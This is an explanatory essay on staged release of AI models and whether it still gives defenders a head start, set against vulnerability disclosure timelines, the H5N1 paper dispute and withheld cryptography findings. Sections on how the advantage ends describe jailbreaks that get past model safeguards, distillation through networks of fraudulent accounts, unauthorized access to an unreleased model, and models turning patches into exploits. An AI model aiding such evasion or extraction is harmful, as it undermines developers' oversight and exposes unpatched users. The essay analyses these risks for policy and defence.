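# Does staged release of AI models still buy time when capabilities are extracted within hours?

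## What staged release is meant to buy, and how the advantage is lost

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps instead of all at once. A developer may begin with a smaller version, a short list of trusted users, or a form of access that it can switch off. The purpose is to gain time for the developer to find out what people do with the model, and for the people who will have to deal with its misuse. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese company training its own model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. If a competitor can start taking a capability that quickly, a schedule with weeks or months between steps may look pointless.

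But 24 hours was only the time it took MiniMax to start extracting. It still had to collect enough material, train on it and produce a working model, and defenders can get a lot done in that time.

### Releasing a model in steps

In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and called this "staged release" (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Larger language models tend to perform better, so releasing a small one first gives the public a weaker tool and lets the developer see early what problems the stronger one may cause.

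A developer can also stage a release by user, opening the model to a chosen group and widening the group later. When the group is made up of defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, the stage is called *early access*. An example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with a small set of organisations and a model named Claude Mythos Preview.

In the remaining form of staged release, the developer delays publishing the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep them on its own computers at first, let customers send requests through an interface (an API), and later publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced a two-week delay for the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because the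 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation during those two weeks.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks six levels of access from fully closed to fully open and puts staged release second. This placement is a little odd, because staged release is a movement between levels rather than a level itself. Staged release also differs from *structured access*, Shevlane's term, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as providing capabilities through controlled interfaces so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Structured access can continue indefinitely, but a developer that intends to publish the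 weights has it only until they are published.

The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes staged release among its examples of safety measures. Developers can limit API access to vetted users, expand access as monitoring results come in, or not offer the weights for download at first. The examples do not include starting with a smaller model. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories.

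### Time for the developer and time for defenders

OpenAI had two reasons for staging the release over nine months. The first was to learn about the risks itself, by analysing them between releases and using what it found in the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. The second was to give others "time to adapt and react". Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers would use the delay to work on countermeasures and that the public would become a little more sceptical of what it reads.

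Fast extraction threatens one of these two benefits, the time that staged release gives defenders outside the company, because that time lasts only while attackers lack the capability. The developer can still learn from early use after a rival copies the model, as long as it has users to watch and can still change the model. Its later corrections, however, will not reach the copy.

This second kind of time is usually called the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, in which society can prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the argument behind the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. The fixed level matters for misuse because a model that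 can help a novice attack a power grid stays dangerous after better models exist, and it keeps getting cheaper to build. Toner concludes that trying to confine such a capability forever would be both ineffective and invasive, and that it is more sensible to use the interval before it spreads. There are two ways to lengthen that interval. Developers can delay wide availability, for example through staged release, or forecasters can predict the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

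A *head start* is the time during which defenders have the capability and attackers do not. It is narrower than an adaptation buffer, which even a hospital without access to any advanced model can still use. Many of the measures Toner sketches, such as stockpiling protective equipment or screening orders for synthetic DNA, need no AI. Early access is meant to create a head start within the buffer.

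The advantages of staged release are worth little if nobody uses them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which helps only if someone is making and distributing a vaccine in the meantime. In cybersecurity, the equivalent work is deciding which defenders need help first, turning a raw model into tools they can operate, and getting the tools to them. They also identify drawbacks of restriction. It delays the benefits of a new model, makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, and divides organisations into those that have it and those that do not. Society bears these drawbacks whether or not the extra time turns out to be useful.

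### How the advantage ends

An attacker may not need a copy of the model. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets a model to do what its safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks) are meant to prevent. Because the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can still detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer can therefore stop a jailbreak after it has begun, provided it notices, but it cannot take back what the attacker has already obtained, such as a working attack program.

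*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Done against the developer's wishes, it leads towards a *usable copy*, a system with roughly the original's capability that its holder can run without the developer's consent. The developer can interfere while the distiller is collecting outputs, but Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one, so interference realistically only delays the distiller and raises its costs. The developer cannot take back outputs already collected. Anthropic also expects that models built this way are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since the distiller wants the abilities and has no need to copy the refusals, though Anthropic is describing its competitors.

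A leak can mean that someone gains unauthorized access to a model on the developer's servers or that the weights themselves get out. The developer can cut off unauthorized access once it finds the intruder. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. Despite the headline, nothing in the account indicates that they took the weights. If the weights get out, the developer permanently loses control of the model. In 2022, according to Solaiman, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked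 after 12 days. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall open-weight models after release and that their safeguards are easier to remove.

Even a developer that prevented all of this *harvesting* could not stop other developers from building something equally good by themselves. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated actors could replicate its results even if it released nothing more. How long this takes is hard to measure directly, but the lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea. AISI found that two open-weight models from 2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026. These figures do not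 isolate independent work, because some of the open-weight developers may have distilled the models they were catching up with. Anthropic argues that their progress depends significantly on distillation. The cause hardly matters to a defender, because the capability becomes downloadable either way.

### Four clocks

It helps to think of four clocks that start with a release and stop at different moments.

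- *First extraction* is the moment when someone begins to take the capability against the developer's wishes.
- *Usable copy* is the moment when the taker has a working system of their own.
- *First serious harm* is the moment when someone uses the capability to do damage of the kind that staging was supposed to prevent.
- *Completed defence* is the moment when the protective measures are in place where they are needed.

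The 24-hour figure applies to the first clock. When Anthropic detected the campaign, MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, so the second clock was still running. In the Mythos episode, outsiders had access within a day but, according to the same report, had not used it for cyberattacks. One of the clocks does not always apply, because an attacker with a good jailbreak can go from first extraction to harm without ever holding a copy.

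Completed defence is the hardest of the four to put a date on. A patch protects nobody until users install it, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Defence also tends to take longer than attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, builds on the observation that a defender must build and test a patch while an attacker only has to weaponise the flaw. Some defences are never completed. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much people can clean up in the most important software with months of private access to such a model, and then asks, "What will never get fixed?" Completion therefore has to mean a stated level of protection, because total protection would never be reached.

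Staged release can give defenders enough time even when extraction begins within a day of public release. Suppose a developer gives a new model to the maintainers of an important piece of software on day 0 and opens it to all customers on day 30. A rival starts distilling it on day 31. The rival needs 45 days to collect outputs and 30 days to train, so it has a usable copy on day 106, which it publishes as an open-weight model. A criminal group downloads the copy and needs 14 days to find a flaw and attack, so the first serious harm occurs on day 120. From day 0, the maintainers spend 20 days finding the flaws and 40 days writing and testing patches, and their users take another 40 days to install them. The defence is complete on day 100, 20 days before the attack.

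If installation takes 70 days instead of 40, as it might where users cannot easily interrupt their systems, the defence is complete on day 130, ten days after the attack. For comparison, the table also shows what would have happened if the developer had released the model to everyone on day 0.

| Day on which each clock stops | Staged, 40 days to install | Staged, 70 days to install | All at once, 40 days to install | All at once, 70 days to install |
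|---|---|---|---|---|
| First extraction | 31 | 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Usable copy | 106 | 106 | 76 | 76 |
| First serious harm | 120 | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Completed defence | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 |
| Ready first | defenders | attackers | defenders too late by 10 days | defenders too late by 40 days |

The speed of extraction makes very little difference in this example. If the rival had waited a week after public release, the attack would have come on day 126, still too early for the slow installers. The example assumes that the safeguards on the public model hold. A jailbreak on day 35 would allow an attack on day 49, and the defenders would lose in either version of the example.

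### When staging is undercut

The comparison with an all-at-once release suggests a test. Staging is undercut when the steps no longer change which side is ready first.

Let *A* be the number of days attackers need between public release and first serious harm, *D* the number of days defenders need once they get the model, and *S* the length of the early-access stage in days. Staging decides the outcome when *D* is larger than *A* but smaller than *A* + *S*. In the example, *A* is 90 and *S* is 30, so staging matters if the defence takes between 90 and 120 days. It makes no difference to defenders who need only 80 days and would win anyway, or to those who need 130 and would still be too late. A longer stage widens the range, but only up to a point, because independent developers do not wait for the public release. If one of them would publish an equally capable model on day 90 anyway, the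 criminals could attack on day 104, even if early access were extended from 30 days to 60.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches a similar position by considering risk thresholds. It argues that whether open release lowers net risk depends on whether defenses adapt faster than open-weight models improve and faster than attackers gain access to them. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in a less prepared one.

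Applying the test to a real case requires the date each side was ready and an estimate of what those dates would have been without the steps. The estimate is difficult because nobody observes the release that did not happen. Mosk (2026) approaches this problem in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* by comparing large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Where no such comparison group exists, the judgment has to rest on how long each side's remaining work would have taken.

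Staged release can also buy enough time for some defenders but not others. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the launch partners of Project Glasswing are among the best-equipped organisations in software, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities chronically underinvest in security. A browser maker that updates its users automatically may be ready weeks before attackers, but a water utility that has to wait for a planned shutdown to install the same fix may not be.

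## Software vulnerability disclosure and the shrinking time to exploit

Security researchers have staged the release of dangerous knowledge for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, keep it secret, or tell the program's maker first and the public later, which is usually called *coordinated disclosure*. Like early access to an AI model, coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders a head start. Security companies have measured for years how soon attackers use a flaw once a fix is available, so there is far more data on this head start than on the equivalent for any AI model.

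### From private report to installed patch

A researcher first reports a flaw privately to the *vendor*, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. The vendor reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. If several vendors ship the same code, as with Linux distributions, they may agree on an *embargo*, a date before which nobody mentions the flaw in public. On that date they release the patch with a short advisory and a public identifier, the CVE number. Users then have to install the patch. A home computer may do this automatically overnight, while a company often tries the patch on a few machines and updates the rest days or weeks later. The researcher publishes the technical details with the patch or later. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher publishes anyway.

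A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, and an *n-day* is one they first use after the patch has come out. Coordinated disclosure mainly protects people against n-day attacks, by ensuring that a patch is available when the public learns of the flaw. It helps much less against a zero-day, because the attackers found the flaw before the researcher did.

Private reporting to vendors came before disclosure deadlines. In the early days, according to Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), people who found flaws often published everything, including a demonstration attack, and users were angry because attackers broke in before they could patch. The industry then swung towards publishing very little, but a vendor under no pressure can leave a flaw open indefinitely. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, set a 45-day deadline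 in 2000. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws, gave vendors 90 days, and The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits the team with popularising that number, which is a convention and not based on any calculation. In 2021 Project Zero added a grace period for users. If the vendor patches within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 before it publishes the technical details.

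### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate publication

There is, however, an economic reason to set a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models disclosure as a game between a vendor and a planner who acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC. The planner sets how long the flaw stays secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release a patch. A quick patch costs the vendor more, while a slow one gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Because users bear most of the resulting damage, a vendor left alone patches later than is best for society. Publishing the flaw makes an unpatched product much more dangerous and increases the vendor's losses too, so the planner can threaten publication to get a patch sooner.

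As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a patch released on day *t* costs the vendor 3,600/*t*, so earlier patches cost more. While the flaw is secret, users lose 1 a day to attackers who have found it independently. Once the flaw is public, they lose 16 a day until the patch appears. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Users' losses | Total |
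|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| 60 days | day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | day 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Immediate publication | day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |

Without a deadline, the vendor waits until day 120, when another day's delay would save it less than 0.25, its share of a day's damage. With a 60-day deadline, it waits only until day 60, because it would lose 4 for each day after that. The total is lowest with this deadline. Immediate publication also produces a fast patch, but it leaves users exposed for 30 days while every attacker knows about the open flaw.

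The result depends on three conditions. First, the vendor must bear only part of the damage, because a vendor that bore all of it would choose day 60 without a deadline. Second, the vendor must be able to work faster. If writing and testing the patch took 80 days whatever the vendor spent, a 60-day deadline would only add 20 days of public exposure. Third, secrecy must keep most attackers from learning about the vulnerability, since otherwise publishing would do little extra harm. Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the quality of the patch and found that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better one. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature, the planner should make the period shorter.

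The invented example also assumes that the danger ends when the patch comes out, but in practice many attackers start work then.

### What attackers can learn from a patch

Anyone who can read a patch can learn what flaw it fixes. Vendors tend to change as little as possible, so comparing the old and new versions shows where the problem was. Defenders use this method too. The discoverers of the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to give any details, so a developer of intrusion-prevention software worked them out from Microsoft's patch to detect attacks, as the developer later recounted for Errata Security.

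In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do some of this work. They gave their system the unpatched and patched versions of five Microsoft programs. It produced an *exploit*, an input that takes advantage of the flaw, for all five, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. Some of the flaws had no public exploit before then. But they counted any input that made the program behave unsafely as an exploit, and several of theirs at first only crashed or froze the machine.

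Errata Security objected that the paper's system automated only one of the steps towards a working attack, and usually the quickest one. But this was little reassurance, because experts could already complete the steps quickly. For a major new flaw, someone probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch, and Errata itself produced one that quickly a couple of times a month.

Vendors deliver patches in waves to avoid overloading their servers, so whoever receives one in the first hour could derive an exploit and attack users who have not had a chance to download it. Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement in which it took about 24 hours for 80% of the observed computers to check Windows Update for a new patch. The group suggested three remedies. Vendors could disguise the changes, though this invites an arms race with better comparison tools. They could distribute the patch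 faster by letting users' computers pass it to each other. Or they could send everyone an encrypted patch and release the short key later, so that all online computers can install it at the same moment. Encryption removes the advantage of receiving the patch first, but users may be attacked while they wait for the key to a patch they already have.

AI has since taken over more of the steps. Hive Security describes a test that Anthropic published in June 2026, in which Claude Mythos Preview received patch information for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the core of Windows. The model showed how to trigger 14 of the Firefox flaws and 18 of the Windows flaws, then built eight working exploits for each program in hours rather than days. Those 16 exploits from 39 patches largely answer the 2008 objection that machines could do only the easy part. Microsoft had rated many of the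 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, and the model could trigger most of those too. Anthropic did not test whether the model could find a victim, deliver the attack or avoid detection, so the results show the time to a working exploit, not the time to an attack.

### What the time-to-exploit figures measure

The time to an actual attack is harder to observe. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, has estimated it since 2018. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) explains that Mandiant counts the days from the release of a patch to the first known use of the flaw in an attack. The number is positive if the attack came after the patch (an n-day) and negative if it came before (a zero-day).

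Mandiant put the average time to exploit at 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–22. The average fell to 5 days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

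The mean time to exploit can be −7 days even when attackers exploit most flaws after the patch. If they exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch and two others 5 and 14 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days and the median is +5. Only zero-days can make the mean negative, because an exploit developed from a patch always comes after it, however quickly attackers work.

Zero-days were already the majority when the average time to exploit was 63 days. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant and found that attackers had first exploited only 42% of them after the patch, so the median was already negative. A few very late attacks kept the mean high, including some in 2019 on flaws patched many years before. A single delay of nine years adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols,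 2024), a Google summary of Mandiant's data, reports that 97 of the 138 flaws exploited in 2023, or 70%, were zero-days. Very late attacks had also become rare. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that only two of the 2023 n-days, flaws first exploited after a patch, took more than six months to be exploited, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter had.

Much of the fall from 63 days to −7 comes from the disappearance of a long tail of late first attacks and a larger share of zero-days. Evidence that attackers got faster in the first weeks after a patch is weaker. In 2018–19, attackers first exploited about 16 of the 25 n-days (about 64%) within a month of the patch, compared with about 23 of 41 (56%) in 2023. The samples are small and Mandiant selected them somewhat differently, but they show no acceleration. The number of zero-days has not surged either. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78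 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). All dates of first attack are uncertain because victims often discover an attack late or never report when it began. Better detection can also reveal earlier attacks even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

AI also explains little of the decline in time to exploit up to 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

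Other figures for the same period seem to contradict Mandiant's. Claw Times puts the time to exploit at 44 days and links it to M-Trends 2026. AlgeriaTech cites the same report for the claim that attackers exploit 28.3% of all CVEs within 24 hours. Rapid7, which sells security products, gives both 5 days and 28.5 days under one heading in its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, and puts the share of disclosed flaws with confirmed attacks at 0.8%. Most of the disagreement disappears once each figure is matched to the set of vulnerabilities it was calculated from.

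| Figure | What it measures | Among which flaws | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 days (Mandiant) | Patch to first known attack | Flaws with known attacks, zero-days included | Mean |
| 44 days (Claw Times) | Time to exploit, starting point not stated | Probably only flaws first attacked after disclosure | Mean |
| 5 days (Rapid7, vendor) | Time until the US government lists a flaw as exploited | Flaws that reach the list | Median |
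| 28.5 days (Rapid7, vendor) | Same as above | Flaws that reach the list | Mean |
| 28.3% within 24 hours (AlgeriaTech) | Speed of the first attack after disclosure | Can only be flaws with known attacks | Share |
| 0.8% (Rapid7, vendor) | Whether any confirmed attack occurred | Disclosed flaws | Share |

Mandiant's 44-day average in 2020 cannot be the same quantity as the −7 for 2025, and both figures could be true of the same year. For example, 30% of exploited flaws might be n-days, first attacked an average of 44 days after the patch, and the other 70% zero-days, first attacked an average of 29 days before it. The mean would then be about −7 days with the zero-days included and 44 days without them.

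The 28.3% cannot refer to all CVEs, because it is about 35 times the share of disclosed flaws that Rapid7 found had been exploited at all. It is plausible as a share of exploited flaws, which would make it roughly 2 in every 1,000 disclosed flaws. The 10-hour figure circulating for 2026 also should not be compared with Mandiant's numbers without knowing which flaws it covers and when the count starts.

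Vendors' figures for the growth in exploitation also need to be read with care. Rapid7 counts 7 exploited high-severity flaws in 2022 and 146 in 2025, a twentyfold rise. But Rapid7 (2023) had reported that attackers exploited 28 of 50 notable flaws from 2022 (56%) within a week of disclosure. The two counts for 2022 must use different definitions, and part of the rise may also come from differences in definition.

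### Exploits in minutes, installation in weeks

In an essay summarised by The Decoder, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, describes two cases from spring 2026 that appear to show the whole arrangement failing.

The first concerns React, a widely used framework for building websites. After React's maintainers released several security patches, Anand downloaded the source code changes and used a language model to help build a working exploit in 30 minutes. Such work used to take experienced people days. This is one expert's account of one case, and Anand did not attack anybody, but it fits well with Anthropic's larger test and with Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

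Installing patches takes much longer. xm4ch1ne cites figures from Edgescan, which sells vulnerability scanning, that put the average time to fix a serious flaw in a web application at 48 to 76 days, depending on the year. Claw Times quotes 74 days from Edgescan's 2025 report and adds that large companies never fix 45% of the flaws in their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in a survey by Automox, which sells patching software, half of organisations needed five days or more or could not say how long they needed. These companies profit from making the gap look wide, and the average for all serious flaws will be longer than the time for the few treated as emergencies. But Hive Security points out that even Microsoft's documentation for managed Windows updates includes an example in which most devices wait seven days before downloading a patch.

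If an organisation takes 55 days to install a patch, cutting the time to exploit from a day to 30 minutes makes little difference, because attackers get almost 55 days to use the exploit instead of 54. But someone who installs patches within a day used to be safe from all but the fastest experts and now may not be. Faster exploits therefore add the most risk for the best-prepared defenders and for anyone who receives the patch late in a staged rollout.

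The number of patches that attackers can study probably matters more than the minutes saved on each. An expert who needs several days per exploit will pick the most valuable flaws and ignore the rest. In 2023, attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin but took much longer to exploit one in Fortinet's network software, even though exploits for it were public almost immediately. Mandiant attributed the delay to the difficulty of getting past several layers of protection. A model that could handle difficult cases with little effort would remove some of that delay.

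In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. The flaw gave attackers full control of nearly any Linux system, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a similarly serious flaw, Dirty Frag, and agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions so that they could prepare patches together. The embargo lasted only a few hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready when the details spread, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

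The exploit in this case did not come from a patch. The embargo failed because Kim was not the only person who knew about the flaw, and an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it.

### Is the 90-day window dead?

Anand thinks none of the assumptions behind the 90-day model still hold. The model assumes that the finder is probably alone, that any other finder will be slow, that the vendor has a comfortable head start, and that attackers need days or weeks after the patch to exploit the flaw. Besides the React and Linux cases, Anand describes an online shop where customers could complete purchases without paying. Ten others had reported the flaw before Anand did, all within six weeks. With that many people reporting it, some attackers had probably found it too.

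The rarity of attacks is a reason to sort flaws by urgency, but it doesn't justify giving a critical one 90 days. Rapid7's 0.8% figure supports the argument that most flaws never lead to an attack, so a slow process usually does no harm. Mandiant's finding for 2023 that 72% of the flaws with a public exploit or demonstration had no known attacks also supports it, and suggests that attackers often lack a motive even when they have the means. But nobody knows in advance which flaws belong to the 0.8%, and that figure comes from years when exploits were hard to build.

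The better reply is that immediate publication, the alternative to private notice, would leave users without patches. Among the flaws that Metrick and colleagues studied, 59% had a patch on the day of disclosure. With immediate publication that share would be close to zero, and users would regularly face what Linux users faced with Dirty Frag, a publicly known flaw with no patch yet. The broken embargo shows how fragile private notice has become, but also why developers need it to prepare patches before a flaw is public.

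The disclosure model supports the same conclusion. If more people find the same flaw independently, users lose more while it is secret. If that loss rises from 1 to 4 a day in the earlier example, the best deadline falls from 60 days to 30. The total cost is then 240, compared with 300 with no deadline and 600 with immediate publication. The best deadline also falls to 30 days if AI tools cut the vendor's costs to a quarter and the daily loss stays at 1. Private notice loses all its value only when secrecy stops hardly anyone from exploiting the flaw, and three striking cases cannot establish how often that happens. They can support Anand's advice that researchers should set shorter deadlines and vendors should start work on a critical flaw as soon as a report arrives.

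The quiet period after the patch is less effective. Project Zero's extra 30 days help users only if attackers need the technical details, and a model that can develop an exploit from the patch alone does not need them. This is clearest for open-source software such as React, where anyone can read the code change.

A patch is still worth installing after attacks have begun. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint as a zero-day in 2025, and three more groups start after the patches came out in July. Time-to-exploit statistics record only that the flaw was exploited before a patch was available, but anyone who had escaped the earlier attacks and patched promptly was protected from the three later groups.

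Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview still have to publish patches for the flaws they find. Outsiders can study those patches with whatever model they have and try to exploit the flaws before users install the fixes. The defenders' head start on a particular flaw therefore ends when its patch comes out, even if the model stays restricted for months.

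## Bird flu papers in 2011–12 and cryptography results in 2026

Coordinated disclosure works because a software flaw usually has a maker who can repair it within weeks. With other dangerous knowledge, there may be no maker to notify, or defenses may take years to build. In 2011 two laboratories learned how a deadly bird flu virus could spread between mammals, and in 2026 two AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. In both cases the US government wanted to limit who saw the details.

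### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By early 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it did not pass easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. By the time Fouchier described his group's result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, he had sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*.

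The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded both groups, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. On 20 December 2011 the government announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board also advised the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could not enforce its advice, and both journals were willing to follow it only if there was a way to share the details with those people.

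The board argued mainly that a pandemic with anything like H5N1's death rate would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could take the details back once they were in print. The researchers replied that health officials needed the details for surveillance, so that they would know which genetic changes to look for and could recognise a dangerous strain in poultry before it reached people. Kawaoka added that leaving out the methods would not stop a capable group, since enough information was already public, and that the virus might evolve in the same direction on its own. Critics doubted that publication would help surveillance much, because many countries with infected poultry analysed few samples, and often too late to act on the results.

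On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium on this kind of experiment. It ended up lasting a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay over publishing incomplete versions quickly. On 30 March the biosecurity board reversed its advice after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. The board changed its position because the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and because it had seen new evidence of their value for surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers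 had arranged the board's meeting to produce that outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier first needed an export licence from the Dutch government, and *Science* published his paper on 21 June.

The board's advice therefore held up one paper for about four and a half months and the other for six. People spent most of that time deciding what to do. The authors explained their results better, and on 29 March the US government issued a policy for reviewing risky research on certain pathogens, so later disputes could start before the experiments were finished. During the moratorium, governments and funders also discussed which laboratories were safe enough for the work. These steps were useful, but there is no sign that health services gained a new vaccine or a much better surveillance network between December 2011 and June 2012.

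Restricted circulation was probably never workable for these two papers. Reviewers, editors and board members already had copies, and Fouchier had spoken about the work in public. US law allowed the government to classify research or leave it open, but there was no established way to give an unclassified paper to some people and keep it from others. The details were most useful in the countries with the most human cases, such as Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam, so the list of recipients had to be long and international. The experts in Geneva concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted circulation in time. Even with such a system, sharing the details widely enough to improve surveillance might have made it impossible to keep them secret.

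### When publishing helps defenders more

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that participants had borrowed many of their ideas from computer security, where disclosure often favours defence. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed asking instead, for each field, whether publishing a result would help attackers or defenders more.

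The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists, how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it, and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway, in which case publication gives them little. These factors all tend to favour publishing software flaws, because the maker can usually write a patch, the internet can deliver it to millions of machines, and attackers are looking for the same flaws.

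AI research can expose weaknesses that are much harder to fix than software flaws. Suppose someone publishes a method for imitating a person's voice from a short recording. The method exploits how people recognise each other by ear, which nobody can patch. A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but every bank has to make the change separately, and a family that gets a call from a supposed relative has no equivalent safeguard. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the experience with software flaws cannot settle the matter for AI, not that AI researchers should publish less across the board.

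The H5N1 dispute suggests that the case for restricting dangerous details also depends on whether defenders need them. A software maker needs to know the exact flaw, but its users need only the patch, so a handful of people can share the secret while millions benefit. But surveillance officers looking for particular genetic changes need to know what those changes are, so the H5N1 details were hard to restrict without losing much of their value.

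### What the companies found and withheld

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and believed to be extremely hard to solve, though nobody can prove it. Cryptographers trust these problems because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them, so a new kind of mathematician, human or artificial, can quickly weaken that trust.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic published both openly because neither affected any system in use. This was an easy decision on the criteria above, since people can respond to a broken proposal by not adopting it.

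In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They did not name the affected systems, but they described the weaknesses as mathematical, so changing a single program would not remove them. The remedy is to move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer schemes based on different mathematical problems and designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a slightly less reassuring account, in which the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

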